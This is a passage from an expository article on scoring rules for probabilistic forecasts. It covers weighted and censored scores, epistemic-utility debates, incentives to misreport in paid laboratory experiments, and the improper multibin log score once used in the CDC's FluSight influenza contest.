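The log score isn't a sum over thresholds, so it needs a different fix. Diks and colleagues proposed two in 2011. One of these, the conditional score, keeps the outcome weight but applies the tilting formula to the forecast before scoring it. The forecaster wants the scored forecast to match the tilted belief, and an honest report makes them match.

However, if the weight is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, the conditional score ignores the stated probability of landing in the region. In the earlier example of a bank's losses above a million dollars, forecasters who put the chance of such a loss at 1% and at 40% can still get the same score. Holzmann and Klar proved that an evaluator can close this gap by adding any strictly proper score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome lands in the region. If that added score is also logarithmic, the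 total is Diks and colleagues' other proposal, the censored likelihood score. For a forecast density *f* and weights between 0 and 1, the penalty is

−*w*(*y*) ln *f*(*y*) − (1 − *w*(*y*)) ln(1 − ∫ *w*(*z*)*f*(*z*) d*z*).

For the bank, this is the ordinary log penalty when the loss exceeds a million dollars. Otherwise it is the log penalty for the stated probability that the loss is a million dollars or less, so all smaller losses count as one outcome. If the chance of a large loss is 1%, the part of the penalty that depends only on the stated chance of a large loss averages 0.06 for someone who reports 1% and 0.51 for someone who reports 40%.

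Holzmann and Klar tested whether weighted scores help pick out the more useful forecast. They drew 100 outcomes from a normal distribution and compared two forecasts. One was correct above zero but put too much probability far below it, and the other was its mirror image. They repeated this 10,000 times. Under the ordinary log score, a standard significance test favored the forecast with the correct upper half in about 2.5% of runs, the rate expected by chance. Under the censored score, with a threshold at or above zero, the test favored that forecast in about 60% of runs. Lerch and colleagues had found no systematic gain from weighting in their simulations. Holzmann and Klar reply that every forecast compared there was already correct in the lower tail, so ignoring that tail couldn't help.

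A weight of zero leaves part of the forecast unchecked, so a forecaster can misreport that part without penalty. An evaluator who wants honest reports everywhere should give every region some weight. These repairs also require a full distribution. Holzmann and Klar note that a single-number forecast gives the evaluator no distribution to reweight.

### Weighting the probability scale

An evaluator may care more about accuracy at some probabilities than at others. A clinic that treats patients whose risk exceeds 10% needs to tell 5% from 15%, but has little use for telling 85% from 95%. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) showed that every proper score for yes-or-no events is a mixture of penalties for decisions made at different cutoffs.

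Suppose someone will act if the reported probability *x* is above a cutoff *t*. Acting needlessly costs *t*, and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − *t*. If the event's probability is *q*, acting has an expected cost of *t*(1 − *q*) and not acting has an expected cost of (1 − *t*)*q*, so acting is better exactly when *q* is above *t*. An honest report therefore leads to the better decision at every cutoff. Adding up the costs over all cutoffs, with a weight *ω*(*t*) on each, gives a penalty of

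- ∫ (1 − *t*) *ω*(*t*) d*t*, from *x* to 1, if the event happens
- ∫ *t* *ω*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *x*, if it doesn't.

The slope of the expected penalty is *ω*(*x*)(*x* − *q*). If the weights are positive, the expected penalty falls until the report *x* reaches *q* and rises after that, so the score is strictly proper.

The beta family uses the weights *ω*(*t*) = *t*^(*α*−1) (1 − *t*)^(*β*−1). Setting *α* and *β* to 1 gives half the Brier score, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. If *β* is larger than *α*, low probabilities get more weight than high ones. When both are positive, the penalty for reporting 0 for an event that happens is *β*/*α* times the penalty for reporting 1 for an event that doesn't.

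An evaluator who wants to penalize a confident miss three times as heavily as a confident false alarm can therefore use *α* = 1 and *β* = 3. Tripling the Brier penalty whenever the event happens gives the same ratio, but it rewards forecasters for reporting a higher probability than they believe. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.25, the two methods compare as follows.

| Report | Expected Brier penalty, tripled if the event happens | Expected beta penalty, *α* = 1, *β* = 3 |
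|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (honest) | 0.47 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.047 |

The drawback is that the incentive to report honestly is weak elsewhere on the scale. Under this beta score, reporting 15% instead of an honest 5% adds 0.0039 to the expected penalty, but reporting 95% instead of an honest 85% adds only 0.00004. Under half the Brier score, each of these misreports adds 0.005. Researchers have since used beta-family scores as rewards for training language models to state probabilities.

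### When importance depends on other facts

Philosophers ran into the problem of outcome weights while asking what makes a set of beliefs good. Epistemic utility theorists evaluate a person's *credences*, or degrees of belief, by their accuracy. Their best-known argument is that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, some other credences that obey those laws are more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

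The argument requires a proper measure of accuracy. Levinstein (2018) illustrates this in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory* with an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. If someone gives each color a credence of 1/3, their total linear penalty is 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. The penalty falls to 1 if they give all three a credence of 0, which is absurd because one of the balls must be drawn.

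Some truths are also more worth knowing than others, and their importance can depend on other facts. One of Levinstein's examples is Lyndon Johnson, who almost lost a Senate race early in his career. Because Johnson went on to become president, facts about his boyhood are worth a long biography. If he had lost that race, the same facts would be true but not worth a long biography. So the weight on a claim can differ between two possible worlds even if the claim is true in both.

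Levinstein proved that no measure of accuracy can allow for this while also meeting four standard requirements. The requirements are that the measure is proper, is differentiable, improves whenever credences move closer to the truth, and is *additive*, meaning it adds up separate scores for separate claims.

A forecasting contest can face the same difficulty. Suppose it asks whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel, and the score counts five times as much if there is a war in the Gulf. A forecaster thinks oil has a 50% chance of passing $100, and that the chance of war is 40% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The average weight is then 2.6 if oil passes $100 and 1.4 if it doesn't. These averages act as outcome weights, so a report of 65% gives the best expected score. If war were equally likely either way, the averages would be equal and the honest 50% would be best.

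Levinstein's proof uses this dependence by shifting a little probability from one world to another where the claim has the same truth value but a different weight. The person's credence in the claim doesn't change, but one of the average weights does, so the best report changes too. Under a proper measure, the best report would have stayed the same.

Janda (2023), in *A scoring rule and global inaccuracy measure for contingent varying importance*, replied with a weighted rule that meets all four requirements. In Janda's example, a fair coin is tossed and the Brier penalty is doubled if it lands tails. A forecaster who believes the probability of heads is 1/2 then does best by reporting 1/3. Janda's rule corrects this by converting the report before scoring it. The conversion leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, turns 1/2 into 1/3, and is linear between these points. The best report is now 1/2, because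 it converts to 1/3. In general, if *P* is the believed probability and *c** is the best report without conversion, the rule converts a report *c* to *c** + *k*(*c* − *P*), where *k* is (1 − *c**)/(1 − *P*) for reports above *P* and *c**/*P* for reports below it.

Janda accepts Levinstein's theorem and holds that the two results are compatible. As Janda reads it, Levinstein showed that a strictly proper score stops being proper when it is given varying weights. Janda instead applies the weights to a score that is not strictly proper by itself, and the resulting weighted score is strictly proper.

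That explanation leaves out the most important difference. Levinstein's proof works whether or not the unweighted score is proper, but it requires the same score to apply before and after the probability moves between worlds. Janda's score depends on *P*, so it changes when the probability moves, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

This dependence makes the rule hard to use, because an evaluator who already knew *P* wouldn't need to ask for a forecast. If the evaluator assumes *P* is 1/2 but the forecaster believes heads has a probability of 0.8, the forecaster's best report is 0.75. Janda concedes that the rule needs a lot of information and knows of no way to avoid this. Philosophers can take *P* to be the person's own credences, but then the measure of accuracy differs from person to person.

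Contest organizers have an easier option if they give up additivity. They can ask for a joint forecast of oil prices and war, adjust its probabilities by the weights, and score the result, as in the conditional score. Because every combination of outcomes has a positive weight, only the honest joint forecast gets the best expected score. A forecaster's score on oil then depends partly on what they said about war. Levinstein considered dropping additivity but doubted that there was good reason to, since the value of an accurate belief about one thing seems separate from one's other beliefs. This objection matters less in a contest, where the aim is only to get honest answers.

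### Unequal penalties for opposite errors

Under a proper score, the true distribution gets the best expected score, but propriety doesn't determine how wrong forecasts rank against each other. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) proved in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that many common proper scores penalize opposite errors unequally. The table gives expected penalties when the truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the forecast has the right mean.

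| Stated standard deviation | Expected CRPS | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.56 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.74 |

Under the CRPS, a forecaster who can't get the spread exactly right scores better by making it too narrow than by making it too wide. This holds for every family of distributions that differ only in scale. Under the log score, making the spread too wide is usually better.

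The difference is large enough to change rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of US Covid-19 deaths under the log score and the CRPS. The four with the widest distributions averaged two ranks higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four with the narrowest averaged 1.75 ranks higher under the CRPS.

Threshold weights can't remove the imbalance. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that no weighting of the CRPS, except zero everywhere, treats both errors of position and errors of spread evenly. If the weight rises as a power of the outcome, the score penalizes a forecast that is too high more than one that is too low by the same amount. An evaluator who emphasizes high values because floods matter may therefore choose, among imperfect models, one that underestimates floods.

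This lets forecasters hedge when conditions may change between the forecast and its scoring. Suppose past data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but by the time of scoring, the standard deviation is equally likely to have doubled or halved. A forecaster who reports 1 has an expected log penalty of 1.98. Reporting 1.46 lowers it to 1.80.

The best hedge can go toward the error that the score penalizes more. For a waiting time with an exponential distribution, the CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too narrow less than those that are too wide. But if the average wait may double or halve from a past value of 1, the best exponential forecast has an average of about 1.14, which makes it wider. Widening the forecast helps because errors on long waits bring larger total penalties. The quadratic score, a version of the Brier score for densities, rewards a narrower forecast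 instead.

This is hedging in a looser sense than tilting, and a smaller flaw. Forecasters who believe that the spread may double or halve can report an average of the two distributions, and under a proper score no other forecast has a better expected score. The incentive to adjust applies to forecasters who know that change is possible but can't say how likely each change is, or whose models can produce only one kind of distribution. Many forecasters are in that position, since few can describe every way their model might fail.

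### Forecasts that influence the outcome

The guarantees so far also assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but public forecasts often do. Suppose a Covid-19 wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. If officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of a wave exceeds one half, every possible forecast is wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) recommends asking for conditional forecasts instead, such as the chance of a wave with distancing and the chance without it. Both can be correct if the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' decision.

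Conditional forecasts can still reward dishonesty, because only the option that the decision-maker takes produces an outcome to score. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes the better option, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Suppose the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better option and an honest 25% for the other. The decision-maker then takes the worse option, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected penalty falls to 0.19.

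Propriety relies on the forecaster being unable to change *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the expected Brier penalty that comes from uncertainty about the event itself. Here the forecaster can change it by steering the decision toward the option whose result is easier to predict.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If there are no limits on how decisions can depend on forecasts, ordinary scores that are better on average for predictable events, such as the Brier score, aren't proper even for the option taken. For example, a decision process might select the less predictable option after every accurate forecast and the more predictable option after a slightly false one.

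One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. In the example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the lie cuts the forecaster's expected reward from 0.5 to 0.25. This gives the forecaster a reason to identify the better option but not to state its probability accurately, so Boeken and colleagues add a proper score that is too small to outweigh the difference between the options. If that score is 0.2 times one minus the Brier penalty, the expected total reward is 0.65 for an honest report and 0.41 for the lie. The evaluator has to know roughly how large the difference between the options is, and the forecaster still has no reason to give exact probabilities for options the decision-maker rejects.

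If the same forecast covers many cases, the evaluator can instead estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the penalty. For an option with *n* outcomes, a success rate of *r* and a forecast of *p*, the corrected Brier penalty is

(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1).

On average, this score equals the squared error of the forecast alone, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision-maker toward predictable options. Calculating it requires at least two outcomes for each option the decision-maker takes, so it can't be used for one-off decisions.

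The decision-maker can also choose partly at random, giving every option a known chance of being chosen, and then divide the score by the chosen option's probability. If an option had a 10% chance, its score is multiplied by ten, so on average every forecast counts equally, however it affects the decision. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed this method in 2011. It gives forecasters an incentive to be honest about every option, but the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that is worse according to the forecasts.

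## Laboratory experiments with paid forecasters

The report that earns the best expected score under a rule predicts what people will say only if they want that score and can work out how to get it. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying people under different rules. They usually can't observe what a participant believes, but similar groups who see the same evidence should hold similar beliefs on average. If groups paid under different rules give different reports, the rule is probably the cause.

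### Reports under a linear rule

The linear rule makes a clear test because forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting 0 or 1 unless their belief is exactly one half. Palfrey and Wang's *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games* (2009) compared it with the log score and the quadratic score (economists' name for the Brier score when it sets a payment). Forty-eight Princeton students took part, 16 under each rule. They first played a simple two-player game in which each player picks green or red, then watched the recorded choices of seven pairs from an earlier experiment. For 35 rounds, they gave the probability that one of the players would pick green next. After each forecast, they saw the forecasts of three other participants, could revise their own, and then learned what the player had picked.

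A participant who gave probability *p* to the color the player picked earned *p* dollars under the linear rule, 1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars under the quadratic rule and 1 + 0.45 ln *p* dollars under the log rule. Total earnings ranged from $17 to $35. Because the log rule has no limit on losses, participants under all three rules had to report probabilities between 10% and 90%. The table covers forecasts before revision.

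| | Quadratic | Log | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 50%, in points | 16.4 | 10.2 | 19.4 |
| Share of forecasts at 10% or 90% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| How often players picked green after a forecast of 10% | 36% | 30% | 53% |
| How often players picked green after a forecast of 90% | 51% | 0% (4 cases) | 37% |

As the theory predicts, the group scored with the linear rule reported the highest and lowest allowed probabilities most often. Its extreme forecasts were useless, since players picked green less often when participants gave it a 90% chance than when they gave it a 10% chance.

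But people paid under the linear rule often didn't give the forecast that would maximize their expected payment. Someone who only wants money would report 10% or 90% for any belief other than 50%, yet two thirds of the forecasts were at other values, including about 30% at exactly 50%. The incentive to exaggerate was also small. For a belief of 60%, reporting 90% instead of 60% raises the expected payment from 52 to 58 cents.

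The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. The quadratic and log rules are both proper, so they should produce the same reports, but their averages differ by 6.3 points, about twice the 3-point gap between the quadratic and linear averages. Palfrey and Wang call the linear forecasts significantly more extreme than both. But their standard errors imply an uncertainty of about 3.5 points on the 3-point gap, so the main evidence that linear forecasts were more extreme than quadratic ones is the share of forecasts at the limits. Participants also saw the forecasts of others in their group of four, so each rule had only four independent groups.

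Palfrey and Wang could not explain why the two proper rules produced different forecasts. Reluctance to lose money may have kept the log group away from the limits, where a wrong forecast cost 4 cents but would have paid 19 cents under the quadratic rule. That doesn't explain why the log group's other forecasts were also closer to 50%.

Nelson and Bessler (1989), in *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, found signs that practice matters. They kept only participants with linear utility, for whom each extra dollar was worth as much as the last. Under an improper rule, these people behaved as the theory predicts when they forecast over many periods, but beginners sometimes missed the best strategy in the first few. Palfrey and Wang do not test whether forecasts grew more extreme with practice, but they report that Nelson and Bessler's linear rule produced more extreme forecasts than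 a quadratic one.

*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, a newer study by Healy and Kagel, found that few people exaggerated under a linear rule. The rule set each of 60 participants' chance of winning $8, and they weren't told which report was best. One question was about a jar where 12 of 20 balls were red. Reporting 100% for red gives a 60% chance of winning, against 52% for reporting the true 60%, but about 90% of participants reported 60%, and only two of the other six reported 100%. When participants answered in teams of two, every team reported 60%. On a question about the capital of Australia, one team member had worked out that reporting 100% gave the best chance of winning but still agreed to report 30%. Healy and Kagel suspect that people are reluctant to lie and not very sensitive to incentives. Their participants answered only a few questions of each type, so the result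 is compatible with Nelson and Bessler's finding that people need practice to exploit a rule.

An improper rule can even make reports look more accurate. In Phillips and Edwards's *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (1966), participants revised probabilities as evidence came in. Suppose someone picks one of two urns at random, one with 70% red marbles and the other with 30%, then draws a red marble, puts it back and draws red again. The probability that the marbles came from the first urn is 84%. People in such tasks usually report a lower probability, an error psychologists call conservatism.

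Phillips and Edwards found that estimates came closest to the correct ones under a linear payoff, although many of those estimates were far too high. The log payoff produced less conservatism, or excessive caution, than the quadratic. The linear payoff's incentive to exaggerate probably offset participants' conservatism. If so, accurate answers are poor evidence that a rule makes people honest. Paid participants learned more than unpaid ones and differed less from one another.

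### Risk aversion and probability weighting

A proper score gives an honest forecaster the highest expected payment, but people may care about more than that. A risk-averse person will accept a slightly lower average payment to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes.

Under Palfrey and Wang's quadratic payment, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it honestly receives 91 cents if the event happens and 51 cents if it doesn't, for an average of 79 cents. A report of 0.65 pays about 88 or 58 cents. This lowers the average by only a quarter of a cent but shrinks the gap between the two outcomes from 40 cents to 30. If the forecaster values a payment by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion, the best report is 0.65.

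Risk aversion affects reports much like an outcome weight does. Under the quadratic rule, the odds of the best report equal the believed odds times the value of an extra cent if the event happens, divided by its value if the event doesn't happen. A risk-averse person values an extra cent more in the outcome that pays less, which is the one they think less likely, so they report a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe. Offerman and colleagues (2009) and Armantier and Treich (2013) studied this effect. Offerman and colleagues proposed a correction that starts by measuring how a person distorts reports about events with known probabilities.

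People may also give probabilities the wrong weight when they choose between gambles. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, describes the usual pattern, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. One standard formula turns a probability *q* into the weight

*W*(*q*) = *q*^*γ* / (*q*^*γ* + (1 − *q*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*),

where *γ* = 1 means no distortion and lower values mean more. Carvalho proves that even if the payments allow perfectly for someone's risk aversion, that person's best report consists of these weights instead of their beliefs. The last column below uses *γ* = 0.6 and assumes no risk aversion.

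| Belief | Best report: quadratic rule, square-root utility | Best report: linear rule, square-root utility | Best report: quadratic rule, weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

The middle column helps explain why Nelson and Bessler screened for linear utility. A risk-averse person still exaggerates under a linear rule, but not all the way to 0 or 1. Some of the forecasts between 0 and 1 in Palfrey and Wang's linear group may therefore have been a good strategy for risk-averse people.

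With weighted probabilities, the best report is 0.5 for every belief from about 0.34 to 0.66, under the linear and log rules as well. That would fit Palfrey and Wang's finding that about 30% of forecasts were exactly 50% under all three rules. But participants would also report 50% under any rule if they had no idea what the player would do.

Economists can remove the effect of risk aversion by paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize. Because participants either win the prize or don't, maximizing the chance of winning is best for them at any level of risk aversion. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that participants paid this way under the quadratic rule behaved as if their utility were linear. This version is now called the binarized scoring rule, and many experimenters adopted it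 as the best available method.

### When people see the incentives

The binarized rule also produces misreports, and they become more common when people know more about how it pays. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that chance, so the correct answer was the number on the screen. A report of *q* gave a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. Participants did this ten times, and after each report they saw balls from the selected urn and updated their answer.

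Danz and colleagues told every group that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning, and varied only what else each group learned. About 60 people took part in each version. The table counts any departure from the stated chance as a false report. The last three columns exclude questions where the stated chance was 50%. The last two show false reports between the stated chance and 50%, and between the stated chance and the nearer end of the scale.

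| Information about payment | False reports, all questions | False reports, stated chance not 50% | Toward 50% | Toward nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning shown for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Rule described in words, without chances | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
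| Feedback after each round, rounds 1–2 | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback after each round, rounds 9–10 | 34.2% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

Of the participants who saw the chances of winning, 15% reported the stated figure all ten times, compared with 50% of those who got no details.

The payments make it attractive to moderate, that is, to report a probability closer to 50% than the true one. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. The overall chance of winning falls only from 84% to 83%. Some participants moderated on purpose. One explained that a 50–50 report gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had selected.

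Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports on questions away from 50% came from the task itself, because that share occurred even without payment details. They attribute about 25% to difficulty in combining the urn's chance with the chance of winning, because the calculator removed about that share. They attribute the remaining 37% to something else about the incentives. These shares are rough, because the calculator may not have helped everyone who needed it.

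Risk aversion is not a good explanation for the misreporting. It shouldn't matter under the binarized rule, and participants' choices between gambles and sure payments didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues also tested the ordinary quadratic rule online, with 60 people in each group. When the urn's chance wasn't 50%, showing participants the payments raised the share of false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%, and attitudes to risk again didn't predict them. Probability weighting could still explain the misreporting, because someone who distorts the urn's chance and the chance of winning separately may still gain by misreporting under the binarized rule.

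To test the incentives alone, Danz and colleagues dropped the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of winning chances. When the chance of red was 20%, most of them turned down the best pair, with 51% choosing one that corresponded to a report closer to 50% and 20% choosing one that corresponded to a report closer to zero.

The feedback group fits the explanation less well than Danz and colleagues suggest. They conclude that reports became more biased toward the center as participants learned how the rule paid. False reports doubled on questions away from 50%, but more than half of the increase came from reports that moved toward the nearer end of the scale rather than the center.

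Repeating a number from the screen is an odd way to measure belief, so Danz and colleagues also reran a well-known study of gender and competition with 142 students. Participants solved addition problems and reported their chance of ranking first in a group of four. When participants did not see the payment details, men reported a chance 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well. When they did see them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Researchers who showed the details could have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

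### Replications and a competing explanation

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalyzed the Pittsburgh data for the Institute for Replication and confirmed the bias toward the center. Their work supports the original calculations but can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test in which 140 people at a conference would predict results of the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part, which was too few to draw a conclusion.

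The main challenge comes from Healy and Kagel's experiment, which compared the binarized rule with a price list. On each line of the list, people choose between getting $8 if the event happens and getting $8 with a stated chance, which rises in steps of one percentage point from 1% to 100%. The line where someone switches reveals their belief. The computer picks one line to count, so misreporting can only give people an option they like less on some lines. An honest answer is therefore best even for people who can't combine probabilities from two stages of chance.

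On the jar question, 97% of individuals answered correctly under the binarized rule, 92% under the price list and 92% with no payment details. For a coin flip, the figures were 85%, 92% and 94%. Hiding the details made little difference on the jar question and helped on the coin flip. Pairs of participants also discussed their answers by chat, which let Healy and Kagel look for deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 8 of 61 teams gave an answer that differed from a belief they had stated, about the same share as under the improper linear rule (4 of 30). Healy concludes that people mostly make mistakes and often have no precise belief to report.

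Healy and Kagel suggest that the Pittsburgh screen caused some of the misreporting. Its slider made exact answers harder to enter. The chances of winning also changed as participants moved the slider, which may have distracted them from the small display of the correct probability. In an online replication with about 100 people per group, Healy and Kagel found that the results depended on the screen design. They caution against calling this a failed replication, because they also changed the participants, instructions and payments.

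The slider alone can't explain the results, since the Pittsburgh group with no payment details used it too. Danz and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored errors of up to 5 points. Distraction by the changing numbers is still a plausible cause. But Healy and Kagel's easy probability questions were a weak test of the bias, because their answers were 50% and 60%, and Danz and colleagues found the bias mainly at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%.

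Other studies suggest that people struggle to understand these rules. Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010) found that participants needed both a clearer display and a short learning period to understand the quadratic rule. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon's *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* found that the binarized rule and a method related to the price list took significantly more mental effort than asking people for their beliefs without a performance incentive.

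### Small stakes and short sessions

Participants in these experiments could gain little money by finding the best report. In Pittsburgh, misreporting by 10 points lowered the chance of winning $8 by one percentage point, an expected loss of 8 cents, and only 2 of the 30 reports counted for payment. Someone who misreported by 10 points every time would have lost 16 cents on average, in a session that paid about $20. Experiments with such weak incentives can show that people dislike or misunderstand a payment scheme, but they reveal little about how hard people would work to exploit one.

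Ordinary risk aversion is also an unlikely cause because the stakes are small. The square-root example treated the payment as the forecaster's only money. If the same person also counts $1,000 in savings, the best report for a belief of 0.7 returns to 0.70. It falls to 0.68 if the payments are a thousand times larger. Higher stakes could therefore make people attend more closely to the rule but also give them a stronger reason to moderate their reports.

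A session of about an hour may also be too short for people to discover a profitable strategy, particularly under a linear rule. Most participants were students who had no expertise in the events and no reputation as forecasters to protect. People who make similar forecasts for years have more chances to learn what a score rewards and more reason to care.

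## Forecasting contests and public scoring schemes

Public forecasting contests avoid some weaknesses of laboratory experiments. Many entrants are specialists, and they forecast for months or years. The organizers publish the scoring rule, so anyone can calculate which report has the best expected score for a given belief. But nobody records what the entrants believe, so it is much easier to show that a rule rewarded misreporting than that entrants misreported.

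### Credit for near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, an influenza forecasting contest, since the 2013/14 season. For years, teams forecast the percentage of doctor's visits that would be for flu-like illness one, two, three and four weeks ahead, as well as the season's start, peak week and peak height. For each quantity, they divided their probability among bins. From 2016/17, these bins were one week wide for timing and a tenth of a percentage point wide for percentages.

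CDC wanted to give credit for forecasts that were nearly right. According to Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, the hosts designed a score in consultation with participants and chose a margin of error too small to affect policymakers' decisions much. The result was the multibin log score. If *p*(*k*) is the probability in bin *k* and the outcome falls in bin *y*, the score is

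ln Σ *p*(*y* + *i*), summed over *i* from −*d* to *d*.

A forecast earns as much for probability placed up to *d* bins away from the outcome as for probability placed on the outcome. The margin *d* was one bin when the forecast quantity was a week, and five bins, or half a percentage point, when it was a percentage.

*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) showed that this score is the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. Blurring replaces each bin's probability with the average probability of that bin and its *d* neighbors on either side. Because the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster gets the best expected score when the blurred forecast matches their belief. Blurring widens a forecast, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by submitting one that is narrower than their belief. Bracher illustrates this with forecasts of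 the peak week, where *d* is 1.

| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score at best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3–5: 33% each | Week 4: 100% | −0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2–6: 8%, 25%, 33%, 25%, 8% | Weeks 3–5: 25%, 50%, 25% | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| Weeks 2–6: 17%, 17%, 33%, 17%, 17% | Weeks 3 and 5: 50% each | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| Weeks 2–6: 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% | Week 3: 91%, week 5: 9% | −0.417 | −0.256 |

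In the last example, a health official who took the report literally would rule out a peak in week 2, even though the forecaster thinks the peak is more likely to fall in that week than in all the other weeks combined.

Blurring adds *d*(*d* + 1)/3 to a forecast's variance, measured in squared bins. If a report exists that blurs exactly into the forecaster's belief, its variance must be smaller than the belief's by that amount. For a percentage forecast, the best report would then have a standard deviation of about 0.39 points if the belief's is 0.5, and about 0.95 if the belief's is 1. The incentive to sharpen is therefore stronger for forecasters who are already fairly sure. Often no report blurs exactly into the belief, and the best report is a row of spikes with gaps between them.

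Bracher tested how much a real team could have gained by reporting something other than its belief. He used the national forecasts that Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the strongest entrants, submitted in 2016/17. He treated each forecast as the team's belief, calculated the report with the highest expected score under that belief, and scored both the forecast and the report against what happened.

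| Quantity | Original forecasts | Sharpened forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Flu-like illness, 1 week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 2 weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| 3 weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| 4 weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Week the season starts | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Height of the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The sharpened forecasts scored better on all seven quantities, by an average of 0.06, which is equivalent to putting about 6% more probability within the accepted margin. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* (Reich, McGowan and colleagues, 2019) describes a combined forecast that four teams built from 21 models for the 2017/18 season. It put an average probability of 0.337 within the margin, 5% more than the 0.321 from CDC's simple average of all the submitted models. The two comparisons cover different seasons and regions, but they suggest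 that sharpening could have changed the rankings.

### Did the flu teams sharpen?

Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. He thinks it could have happened by accident, because forecasters commonly adjust their models to do well on past seasons under the contest's own score, and they might not notice that some of the improvement came from sharpening their forecasts.

Reich and colleagues say that they did not modify their forecasts to exploit the score, but the four teams' combined forecast could still have been sharpened by accident. The teams had tuned most of the 21 models to the proper log score, but they chose the weights for combining them by maximizing the multibin score over seven past seasons. The combined forecasts for those seasons were often too wide, whereas much sharpening should have made them too narrow. The forecasts for 2017/18 showed some signs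 of being too narrow, but that season was one of the most severe in 15 years, and surprising outcomes make even honest forecasts look too narrow.

This is a weak test because the method allowed little hedging. A weighted average of existing forecasts can give more weight to the sharper ones, but it can't produce the spikes and gaps in Bracher's best reports. A single flexible model tuned directly to the multibin score would have allowed more hedging.

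A team could also win without sharpening its forecasts. Brooks and colleagues used the proper log score to choose the weights for their combined forecast. The CDC still ranked that forecast the most accurate of 14 submissions in 2015/16, when it ranked submissions by the multibin score alone.

Bracher first published the criticism as a letter in 2019. Nicholas Reich and seven colleagues, including CDC scientists, replied with *Scoring probabilistic forecasts to maximize public health interpretability*, which discussed how useful different scores are in public health. Reich's group had already acknowledged that the multibin score was improper. Its supporters argued that it measured accuracy that matters in practice, and that the score changed little when CDC later revised its data. Bracher answered that CDC could rank teams by the ordinary log score and publish measures that are easier to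 understand alongside it.

The CDC adopted the ordinary log score starting with the 2019/20 season, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's letter and the reply to it.

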